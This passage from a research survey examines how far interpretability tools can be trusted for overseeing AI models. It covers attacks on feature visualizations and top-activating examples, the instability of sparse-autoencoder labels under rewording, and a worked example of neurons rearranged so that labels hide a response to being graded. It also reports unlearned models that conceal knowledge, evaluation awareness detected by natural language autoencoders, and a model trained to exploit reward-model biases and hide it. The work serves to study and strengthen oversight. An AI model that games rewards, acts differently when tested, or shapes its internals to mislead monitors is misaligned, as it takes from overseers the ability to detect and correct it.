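A visualization shows where a unit responds most strongly, but knowing a function's maximum gives very little information about the rest of it. Geirhos and colleagues proved this as a theorem. Suppose a unit's response always lies between 0 and 10. Someone who knows only this can guess 5 for every image and never be off by more than 5. For a neural network, also seeing the two images that produce the highest and lowest responses doesn't improve that guarantee. Whatever rule the person uses to predict responses from the two images, there is some unit with the same two images for which the rule is off by at least 5 on some image.

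The visualizations can't even guarantee a correct answer to the much easier question of whether a unit's response to a new photograph will be closer to its maximum or its minimum. Guarantees are possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input, or, for the easier question, when the response is known to change slowly enough from one image to the next. This worst-case result rules out a general guarantee that visualizations are reliable, but it doesn't show that most units in real networks behave so differently from their visualizations.

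Geirhos and colleagues tested an ordinary Inception-V1 that nobody had tampered with. If a "cat" visualization explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They scaled the similarity score so that two photographs of the same class would get 1 and two photographs of different classes would get 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, visualizations scored close to 0, which means the activations for a cat visualization resembled those for cat photographs about as little as they resembled those for photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

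So the visualization activates the "cat" unit largely by a different route, and this difference arose in ordinary training, without an adversary. The check covered one network and one standard visualization method. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses about a unit but not to confirm them, and they don't consider visualizations reliable for an outside auditor.

### Photographs that stand for a unit

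Most written labels are instead based on top-activating examples. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* that these examples can be changed too. They fine-tuned AlexNet, an early image classifier, to keep its predictions while its units stopped responding to the photographs that had previously activated them most.

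Making a single unit look as if it represents something else is almost trivial, because a network can do without one unit. Deleting it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The researchers therefore targeted every unit in a layer at once, which rules out simply switching them off. For the units they show from the last layer of this kind, the photographs that activated each unit most strongly were almost all new and usually showed different things. Accuracy was 56.2 percent, less than half a point below normal. Earlier layers, which respond to edges and colors, were harder to change.

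In a more targeted version, the researchers tried to make goldfish photographs activate every unit in the layer most strongly. For many units, several or all of the ten photographs with the strongest activation were then of goldfish, and accuracy was 56.3 percent. The rest of each unit's behavior changed less. When the researchers ranked a large set of photographs by how strongly they activated a unit, the correlation between the rankings before and after averaged 0.65. An auditor who looked only at the top ten would see a goldfish detector, but would probably still find much of the unit's earlier behavior in a wider sample.

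The correlation also distinguishes two outcomes that look the same if you see only the top photographs. A label misleads when the top of the ranking changes but most of the rest survives. When Nanfack and colleagues only pushed the old photographs down, the correlation averaged 0.53, but for some units it was close to zero. Those units have a new role, so a labeler that describes their new photographs isn't mistaken. The researchers also checked whether a unit's old role had moved to another unit, where an auditor could have found it again. They saw little sign of this, though they say their measures may be imperfect.

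Nanfack and colleagues then used MILAN, a tool that writes text descriptions of units in image networks, to find 200 units with descriptions related to people. The top photographs for many of these units showed mostly one gender. After fine-tuning, the photographs were more evenly mixed, and for one unit the measure of balance almost doubled. The network was still about as biased as before. The gap between men and women in how often it correctly recognized a baseball player was 76.9 percentage points before fine-tuning and 73.1 after. They judged success by the photographs rather than by new descriptions, so the result shows that a labeler's input changed but not that its descriptions would change too.

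Nanfack and colleagues proposed no defense, but comparing their results with the work on visualizations suggests one. Their fine-tuning replaced the top photographs but left the synthetic visualization nearly unchanged, so one unit with mostly goldfish photographs still had a visualization that suggested cats. Bareeva and colleagues got the opposite result. The visualization of their manipulated rifle feature showed a penguin, but the feature's top 100 images included no penguins. They suggest checking the top real images to detect the manipulation. To measure how much the set of top images stayed the same, they divided the number of images in both the old and new top 100 by the number in either. The result was 0.84 for the rifle feature and 0.56 for the wolf spider unit, and nearly all the images they displayed still showed the right subject.

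An auditor who used both kinds of evidence would therefore have noticed a mismatch in either case. But each group tried to change only one kind, and Geirhos and colleagues warn that even the combination may not be reliable. Bareeva and colleagues also acknowledge that looking at real images works less well on inputs unlike the test data.

### Language model features and changed inputs

Researchers have tested whether small changes to a text alter which features fire in a language model. They did not change the models or the labels, so the results apply to a user who chooses words carefully, or to ordinary rewording, not to a developer who trains a model to mislead.

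Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed one token at a time in short texts and compared the strongest SAE features before and after. They worked with two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. Their measure is the share of the strongest features that two texts have in common:

overlap = (features on both lists) / (length of each list)

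When an automated search chose the token, the new text shared only about 20 to 30 percent of its strongest features with the original. A search aimed at the features of an unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with that text. The search could also switch off about 90 percent of the individual features that the researchers selected.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the model's own representation of the text had also changed. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to detect broad properties such as whether a request was harmful. The probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often on the altered texts than on the originals, and usually less than that. So the activations still contained this information, even though the list of SAE features had changed. This supports the conclusion that the SAE is the fragile part,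 but only for broad properties, because a single new word can change the finer meaning of a sentence, and some features should change with it.

When the researchers replaced a word with a synonym without searching for a harmful effect, the overlap fell less, to between 66 and 73 percent, and none of the individual features they tracked switched on or off. Ordinary rewording may therefore matter much less to an overseer who watches a few chosen features than to one who reads the whole list. But someone who searched for the right word could still easily switch off the chosen features.

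Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a similar test on five small open models. They used SAEs and also transcoders, which are trained to reproduce what one part of a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. For each text they took the 20 most active features and calculated the Jaccard index:

J = (features on both lists) / (features on either list)

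If two lists of 20 share 14 features, they contain 26 different features, so J is 14/26, or 0.54. Li and colleagues' overlap measure would be 14/20, or 0.70, for the same lists, so the two sets of results are closer than they look. Ladner and Althoff tried three levels of rewording. They replaced one word with a synonym, replaced all the content words before a chosen target word, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. The table shows the Jaccard index for SAEs, averaged over layers.

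| Model | One synonym | Many synonyms | Rephrased sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

For GPT-2, the two lists would share about 11 of their 20 features after one word is replaced with a synonym, and fewer than 5 after the whole sentence is rephrased. For Gemma 2 2B, they would still share about 14 after a rephrasing. Transcoders, tested on four of the models, scored between 0.57 and 0.79 with one synonym and between 0.31 and 0.54 with a rephrased sentence. All of these numbers are upper limits, because a more thorough search might find wordings that change the list further.

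In one example, the strongest features in a request about growing a culture had labels about cultivating a pathogen. After a small change of wording, the strongest features had labels about workplace culture. An auditor who relied on those labels would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

Ladner and Althoff say that only the interpretation changed in this example, and nothing about the model. Its weights didn't change, but its activations may have. They acknowledge elsewhere that a model may behave differently when the wording changes, and that the underlying model predicted a different next token after 21 percent of the single-synonym changes. A replacement from a list of synonyms can also have the wrong sense for the context. Some of the drop in the table therefore comes from features that correctly reflect a change in how the model processed the text, and the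 Jaccard index doesn't measure how much. A high index doesn't prove that an SAE is good either, because, as the researchers point out, an SAE with the same harmless features active on every input would score a perfect 1.

They therefore also measured how closely an SAE reproduces the model's activations when the wording varies. For one layer of GPT-2, they retrained the SAE to keep this error small across a whole region of nearby inputs, which lowered their proven upper limit on the error by about 90 percent. The features were still not very stable. For only two or three of the 20 strongest features on a text could the researchers prove that the feature would stay in the top 20 under every rewording they considered. They attribute this instability mostly to GPT-2, since the retrained SAE follows the model more closely. If so, better SAEs will make labels more faithful but not necessarily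 more stable.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to features

None of the attacks on image networks shows that a network comes to produce misleading evidence without anyone intending it. Research on ordinary fine-tuning of language models suggests the opposite, since training tends to leave traces that an overseer can interpret. That research did not cover the separate problem of a model rewarded for looking harmless to a labeler.

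*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, some gave risky financial advice, and some hid a secret word while giving hints about it. Minder and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, and averaged the differences between their activations on the first five tokens of each sample.

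They then translated the average difference into the tokens it most resembled, or amplified it, added it to the model's activations and read what the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the tokens included "Culinary". With the amplified difference added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a quantum physicist with text about baking methods. Another model had developed a preference for cats after being trained only on lists of numbers, and its tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

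An agent built on GPT-5 used this evidence to work out what each model had learned. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it did more than twice as well at naming the broad purpose and over 30 times better at naming specific details. The models ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, so the effect wasn't limited to the smallest ones.

However, Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. Every training example shared a theme, so the model learned to keep that theme slightly active always, even on unrelated text. When they removed this constant shift, the model did worse on its training material and better on other text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though in some cases the model then learned its intended behavior less well. A company that trains a chatbot on varied conversations is already mixing its data,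 so the researchers warn that results from narrowly trained models may not apply to such chatbots. Finding no trace after broad training would be weak evidence that the model had learned nothing worrying.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), tools trained to describe the activations of four models also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of those models without retraining. Quality fell noticeably only for the largest, which has 70 billion parameters.

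Shone and Dunlap offer a reason for this. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. Their test models included some with backdoors (behavior that a particular input triggers) and some that had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice in a narrow domain. If fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing neurons act, labels for the original model are still a useful starting point for overseeing the fine-tuned one.

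Their other case study concerns unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They examined 23 models that others had trained to forget cybersecurity material. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news account of the work, some of these models scored close to 25 percent on a four-option multiple-choice test, which is what guessing would give. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had originally answered correctly. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some suppressed answers back to first place.

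Here the behavioral test was misleading and the internals were informative, the reverse of the case with the image networks. The news account stresses that the hiding is an effect of training and was not deliberate on the models' part. Developers had rewarded low scores on dangerous topics, and for most of the methods, suppressing the answers was apparently enough to earn the reward.

However, labels that describe only what makes a neuron fire could miss some of what training changed. With four of the unlearning methods, the answer seemed to form partway through the model and then disappear near the output. Training had made neurons that were already active on all text 3 to 50 times stronger, and hundreds of times stronger with one method. A label such as "active on all text" would be correct before and after this change, so an overseer who compared the two labels would see no difference.

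## Which lessons from attribution carry over to feature labels?

A model that can keep its behavior while its attributions change may also be able to do so while its feature labels change. The experiments on image networks make this plausible, but most of them altered pictures rather than written labels. The claim about labels also requires more than the claim about attributions, which is easier to see when the two are compared directly.

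For any classifier, the theorem by Anders and colleagues guarantees another that gives the same outputs on every realistic input but has explanations close to a chosen target. The matching claim for labels is that for a subject model M, there is another model M′ that meets three conditions:

- M′ gives the same outputs as M on every input it meets in use
- the labels of M′ look harmless where those of M would not
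- the labels of M′ still score well on the labeling corpus

The third condition is needed because labels usually come with a score, and an overseer will distrust a low one. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) gives a reason not to trust a high score either. It studied simple models that a company might offer to explain an unfair model. The misleading explanations agreed closely with the unfair model's decisions, even for people outside the group they were built on, so measuring agreement did not expose them.

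For labels, the claim rests on three premises instead of a proof:

1. Many internal arrangements produce the same behavior.
2. The labeler sees only a limited sample of what a feature does.
3. Something pushes the model toward arrangements with misleading labels.

The first two would make misleading labels possible. Only the third would make them likely.

### A neuron that fires in two contexts

Suppose a model has a neuron *a* that outputs 1 on text about financial audits, and a neuron *b* that outputs 1 when a message tells the model that someone will grade its answers. Otherwise both output 0. The next layer combines them into a number for how cautiously the model replies:

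caution = 2a + 5b

Now replace the two neurons with u = a + b and v = a, and change the next layer's weights to match:

caution = 5u − 3v

On audit text, u and v are both 1, so caution is 5 − 3 = 2, as before. On a grading message, u is 1 and v is 0, so caution is 5, also as before. The two models give the same answer to every possible input.

Suppose the labeling corpus contains text about audits but no grading messages. In the original model, *b* never fires on the corpus, so the overseer sees a neuron without a label and knows something is missing. In the new model, *u* and *v* fire on exactly the same passages. Both get the label "financial audits" with a simulation score of 1, so the overseer no longer sees an unlabeled neuron.

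Including a few grading messages in the corpus might not help. Suppose they make up 1 percent of the excerpts on which u fires. A labeler given 40 random excerpts from this set has a 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent, chance of getting no grading messages. If one then appears in a detection test with 200 excerpts, missing it lowers the label's score by half a percentage point.

Scoring the label on text from real use helps only if grading messages are common there. If u fires on 10 of every 1,000 tokens because of audits and on another 10 because of grading, the simulation score drops to about 0.70. If it fires on only one token in 1,000 because of grading, the score is still 0.95.

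Slack and colleagues attacked LIME with a model that applies one rule to LIME's altered copies and another to real records. Neuron u responds only to audits on the labeling corpus, but to both audits and grading in use. In both cases, the explanation is based on one set of inputs and the model is used on another. Unlike their model, neuron u needs no detector to tell the two sets apart, because the labeling corpus contains no grading messages.

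Labels are also more vulnerable than attributions in one respect. Gradients, LIME and SHAP depend only on the function a model computes, so the attacks on them needed models whose outputs differed on some inputs, if only unrealistic ones. The two models here give the same output on every input and still get different labels. A method that describes internal parts can't have the implementation invariance that Sarpong and Commey list among the desirable properties of attributions.

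### Do networks really contain many arrangements?

The arithmetic shows that alternative arrangements exist, but not that trained networks use them or that anyone could tell whether they do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

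The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both inside the same network. They also found many subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and several valid but incompatible interpretations of a single subnetwork. So even with complete access to a network, the usual tests didn't single out one explanation.

However, some of this variety may come from the tools. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five language models for circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. The task was to continue a sequence by copying an earlier part of it. They varied how common the copied tokens were and ran each search three times, producing 75 circuits.

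The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found with one kind of token generally worked for the others. The connections that most conditions shared recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The search had apparently been choosing among redundant connections. When the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules as a control, the same method did find real differences.

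This is a good reason not to count every difference between two explanations as a difference in the model. But Makou and colleagues compared connections between large components and did not test the features inside them, which labels describe. A tool whose output can change while the model stays the same should also give an overseer little reassurance. And in the image networks, fine-tuning did produce misleading arrangements, usually with a small loss of accuracy, so the premise holds at least for networks trained for the purpose.

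### How much of a feature does the labeler see?

The evidence for a limited sample is stronger and comes from ordinary models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether labels hold when the same content appears in another language. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert one into the other without loss.

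Karne took 300 sentences and selected SAE features of Gemma 3 27B that fired on both the English version and a reworded Russian version. The features' labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes" or "political leaders". If such a label is right, the feature should also fire on the Serbian version. The table shows how often it didn't, at an earlier and a later layer.

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
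|---|---|---|
| Reworded English | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Original Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The "Olympic athletes" feature, for example, missed a sentence about a Polish skier when the sentence was written in Cyrillic. In a manual check of some of the features that failed, the labels were largely accurate on the features' strongest examples. Labels from a second developer's model showed the same pattern. The failures were most common in the forms of text that are probably rarest in training data.

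Unlike neuron u, which fires where its label doesn't predict it, Karne's features fail to fire where their labels predict they will. This error is more dangerous if an overseer uses a feature as an alarm. Karne notes that a more general feature may fire instead, so the model may still have detected the content.

There is still a respectable reason to expect short labels to hold beyond their corpus. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1946 that any set of observations fits absurd hypotheses as well as sensible ones. Every emerald seen so far is green, but each is also "grue", meaning green until some future date and blue afterward. People rightly prefer "green", and the label "audits" looks preferable to "audits and grading messages" for the same reason.

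*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) proves a theorem about when this preference is safe. A hypothesis that depends on few properties of the input will carry over to new data if the old and new data overlap enough on the properties that matter or that the hypothesis treats as mattering, even if the data differ in every other way. So the label "audits" should still hold when the topic or style changes in ways that don't affect the neuron. But whether a message mentions grading does affect u, and the corpus has no overlap with real use on that property. The theorem therefore supports trusting labels on ordinary text, but not in the case an overseer worries about most.

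### What would push a model toward misleading labels?

In the attribution experiments, the researchers put direct pressure on the explanation by including it in the training loss. Feature labels can't be pressured as directly, because a separate model writes them. The pressure would have to come from a penalty on a feature's activations, a reward based on the finished label, or a developer's choice among several versions of a model. The last of these is weak, because picking the cleanest of ten versions conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about what the overseer prefers.

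Without any pressure, there is no reason to expect mistakes in labels to favor the harmless reading. Ordinary training may even work slightly against it. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which for the next layer is 2² + 5² = 29 in the original example and 5² + 3² = 34 after the change. If the penalty is λ times this sum, it is 5λ lower for the original arrangement. A penalty on visible "grading" features would have to exceed 5λ to reverse this advantage, but λ is usually very small.

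This premise depends mostly on how the developer uses the labels. It is false, or nearly so, if nobody uses them to train or select models, and it becomes more plausible the more directly they affect training. Measuring how much real models change in response requires experiments that train on internal signals.

### Where a label can go wrong

An attribution usually comes from one calculation. A label passes through several stages, and each can lose or distort the information an overseer needs.

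| Stage | What can go wrong | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary of features | The SAE leaves out or distorts part of the activation | Measure what the SAE fails to rebuild |
| Labeling corpus | A relevant context is missing | Add text from real use |
| Choice of excerpts | The sample hides weak or rare activity | Sample from the whole range |
| Labeler | The description is wrong, vague or misleading | Use a second, unrelated labeler |
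| Scorer | It shares the labeler's mistakes | Test predictions against new activations |
| Reader | A partial description passes for a complete one | Test what the feature does to the output |

If each of the first five stages independently preserved 90 percent of warning signs, only 59 percent would reach the reader.

The dictionary stage has no counterpart in attribution. In tests on GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff found that when the wording varied, the difference between the model's activations and the SAE's reconstruction of them grew in later layers. Both the mathematical bound on this difference and the largest differences they could find grew, so the growth was not just the result of a loose bound.

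*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (*A Geometric View* (2026)) reports a similar loss for a small set of photographs. A simple classifier trained on the original activations recognized the categories with an F1 score of 0.998, while the best combinations of features from two types of SAE reached 0.897 and 0.752. The classifier's training made more use of labeled examples, so part of the difference may not be due to the SAEs.

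An SAE can also learn the wrong part of a pattern. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) analyzes a simplified case in which a behavior takes many forms but usually comes with the same few words. Because an SAE represents each activation with few features, it can capture those words and miss the rest of the behavior. A feature labeled "step-by-step reasoning" might then respond mainly to "first" and "therefore", and fail to activate when the model reasons without them.

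The labeler is a different kind of weak point because it is itself a language model. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) showed that language models used as labelers can produce misleading labels that an overseer accepts.

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. Feature labels need a similar checklist. An overseer learns little from "Financial audits, score 1" without knowing the dictionary, the corpus, how the excerpts were chosen, and which labeler and scorer were used.

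### What the overseer can do that an auditor could not

The hypothetical auditors in the attribution studies often had only a model's predictions and explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a company can mislead an auditor who relies on explanations and does not inspect the model, even when the model's predictions are public. A developer overseeing its own model has the weights, and everything that access allows would help with neuron u.

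The overseer can test a label on new inputs. The labeling agent by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando already writes test cases meant to refute its own labels. A single grading message would refute the label "financial audits", but only if a person or program thought to try one.

Intervening on neurons doesn't require that guess. If the overseer switches off v on ordinary audit text, caution rises from 2 to 5, and the model replies as carefully as if someone were grading it. If u and v carried the same information, switching one off should not produce a new kind of behavior. The overseer can therefore learn, without finding a grading message, that u does something besides detecting audits.

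The weights also show how the next layer uses each neuron, which labels for single neurons can't. Two neurons have the same label, but the next layer adds one and subtracts the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that feature analysis describes activations in isolation, while many behaviors arise from components working together across layers.

Refitting the dictionary would undo the rearrangement. The activation (u, v) is (1, 1) on audit text and (1, 0) on grading messages. An SAE trained on both kinds of text would tend to give each its own direction, because training favors describing each activation with one feature rather than two. An SAE trained only on audit text would have only the direction (1, 1). Its closest reconstruction of the activation on a grading message would be (0.5, 0.5), which leaves half of the squared length unexplained. A sudden rise in this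 error during real use would be a warning even if nobody had thought to test grading messages.

Finally, the overseer can compare versions of a model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier work at OpenAI that began by selecting the SAE features whose activations differed most before and after a problematic round of fine-tuning.

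These advantages are harder to use in a large model. With 131,000 features in one layer, there are about 8.6 billion pairs in which one feature might cancel another. SAEs always leave some error, so a small rise in it is easy to miss. A refitted dictionary may also differ for reasons unrelated to the subject model. Paulo and Belrose, cited in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), report that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. The overseer can check any particular suspicion quite thoroughly but can't check everything, and labels are supposed to show where to look.

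### Should the subject model label itself?

A developer's most capable labeler may well be the subject model or a closely related model. Some evidence suggests that using such a labeler improves the labels. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B. They fed each feature's direction into the explaining model without showing it any excerpts.

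A judge then rated how closely the descriptions matched existing labels, from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 on its own features, while Qwen3 8B, from another developer, scored 70. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, or 74 after extra training to translate between the two models' activations. The gap was wider for whole activations, which the models had not trained on. Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.50, compared with 0.34 for the better version of the 70B model and 0.21 for Qwen.

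*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) likewise found that a model's explanations of its own answers predicted its behavior better than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger.

But the advantage in labeling features seems to come from similar activations rather than deeper self-knowledge. The older Llama 3 8B described the features of Llama 3.1 8B just as well as Llama 3.1 8B did. A labeler that reads excerpts never processes the activations directly, so it may gain nothing from being related to the subject. The experiment also used existing automated labels as training targets, so a high rating partly means that a model has learned to repeat their mistakes.

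Related models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. Models that graded others overrated weaker ones, especially those from their own company or family. If the labeler and the scorer are related, a high score may show only that they misread the excerpts in the same way.

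Choosing an unrelated labeler reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. None of these studies measured errors in feature labels, but nothing suggests that labeling is an exception.

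Having a model label its own features adds a risk beyond shared errors, because training the model also changes the labeler. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to avoid alarming language about itself. If the chatbot then labeled its own features, it might write "careful wording" where it used to write "concealment". The labels would sound more benign even though the features had not changed, and this could happen without any intent on the chatbot's part.

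Lermen and colleagues suggest using entirely separate models for labeling. An overseer could also use a frozen copy of the subject from before its latest training, and the result for Llama 3 8B suggests that this would lose little accuracy if the two versions were close. The overseer could run both labelers and send the features on which they disagree to a person. This would still miss features that both label wrong in the same way.

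## Are free-text descriptions of activations harder to game?

Free-text descriptions are harder to game in one respect, because they depend less on which passages the labeling corpus contained. A feature's label stays the same whatever the model is reading, but a free-text description covers the activation the model has just computed. However, the usual score for these descriptions mostly measures whether they identify the right activation, and it fails to catch many false claims.

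Neurons u and v from the earlier example both got the label "financial audits". Their activations are (1, 1) on audit text and (1, 0) on a message about grading, but the labels don't show this difference. A tool that reads the whole activation receives different inputs in the two cases, so it can describe them differently. Whether it does depends on how researchers train it.

### Verbalizers and oracles

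An activation verbalizer is a language model that turns a single activation into text. A researcher runs the subject model on some input, copies its activation at one token and one layer, and puts it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word. The verbalizer then continues the prompt with a description. Language models can do this to some extent without being trained for it, but training makes them much better.

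An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in or whether the model suspects it is being tested. To train one, researchers need activations whose content they already know. For example, they might tell the subject model to bring up quantum mechanics in its next answer, take an activation from later in the conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about what the model will say. The oracle then has to generalize from such cases to things like hidden goals, where nobody knows the correct answers.

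The oracle can also guess from the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10 percent in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a query about electronic locks, it confidently made up a story about memorable brand names. Their minimal training recipe probably made both problems worse.

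### How a natural language autoencoder works

The main subject of that paper, which came out of Anthropic in May 2026, is the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It needs neither questions nor known answers. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer reads an activation and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training reduces the difference between the two:

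loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and |h − ĥ|² is the squared distance between them. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean activation every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

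A fresh copy of the subject model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarize what a language model might be "thinking" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activations from the summaries. This training brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

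Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer described new activations and received more reward the more accurately the reconstructor rebuilt them from its descriptions, while the reconstructor kept learning from those descriptions.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. When the researchers left out the supervised start in early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The supervised start and a penalty for moving too far from its style keep the descriptions in plain English. But the supervised start also means the descriptions begin as one model's guesses about what another model is thinking.

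NLAs take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A trained NLA generates about 500 tokens per activation, so describing the activation at every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### What Anthropic's tests found

A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could develop a hidden code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or shuffled their points, and then reconstructed the activations from the altered text. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The FVE fell much more when they condensed the descriptions or removed contradictions, but those changes also remove information.

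The descriptions did contain many confabulations, which are specific false claims not meant to deceive. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though the FVE improved greatly. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm anything important by other means.

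One way to confirm a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, though some of its completions were odd.

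In another experiment, the prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that the model would get a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. This edit didn't mention the answer, so it is better evidence that the description had captured something the model's choice depended on. However, the behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

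NLAs have also helped explain behavior that nobody had planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it, often before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

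The most important use for oversight is detecting evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as aware if any of the tokens' descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5 percent of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, the rate was 26 percent on a popular coding benchmark, 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding, and below 1 percent in ordinary conversations with users.

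The 5 percent threshold is low, because a response counts as aware if only one of its 50 descriptions indicates awareness. If each description had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 5 percent of responses would count as aware by accident. The researchers set the threshold to allow for such errors, after their check flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions that were not tests. The higher rates are harder to attribute to such errors. Measured awareness also rose when the researchers steered the model toward representing a test, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. But on a test in which the model could use blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly, so a low rate does not show that a model is unaware.

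The researchers also gave NLAs to an AI agent that had to work out why a model misbehaved. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Agents with an NLA found this motive in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts without seeing the model's training data, but agents with other interpretability tools and no NLA found it in less than 3 percent. SAE features pointed to individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not to the motive behind them. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from an NLA that read a later layer mentioned the quirks but not the motive.

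### Would a verbalizer report what the subject hides?

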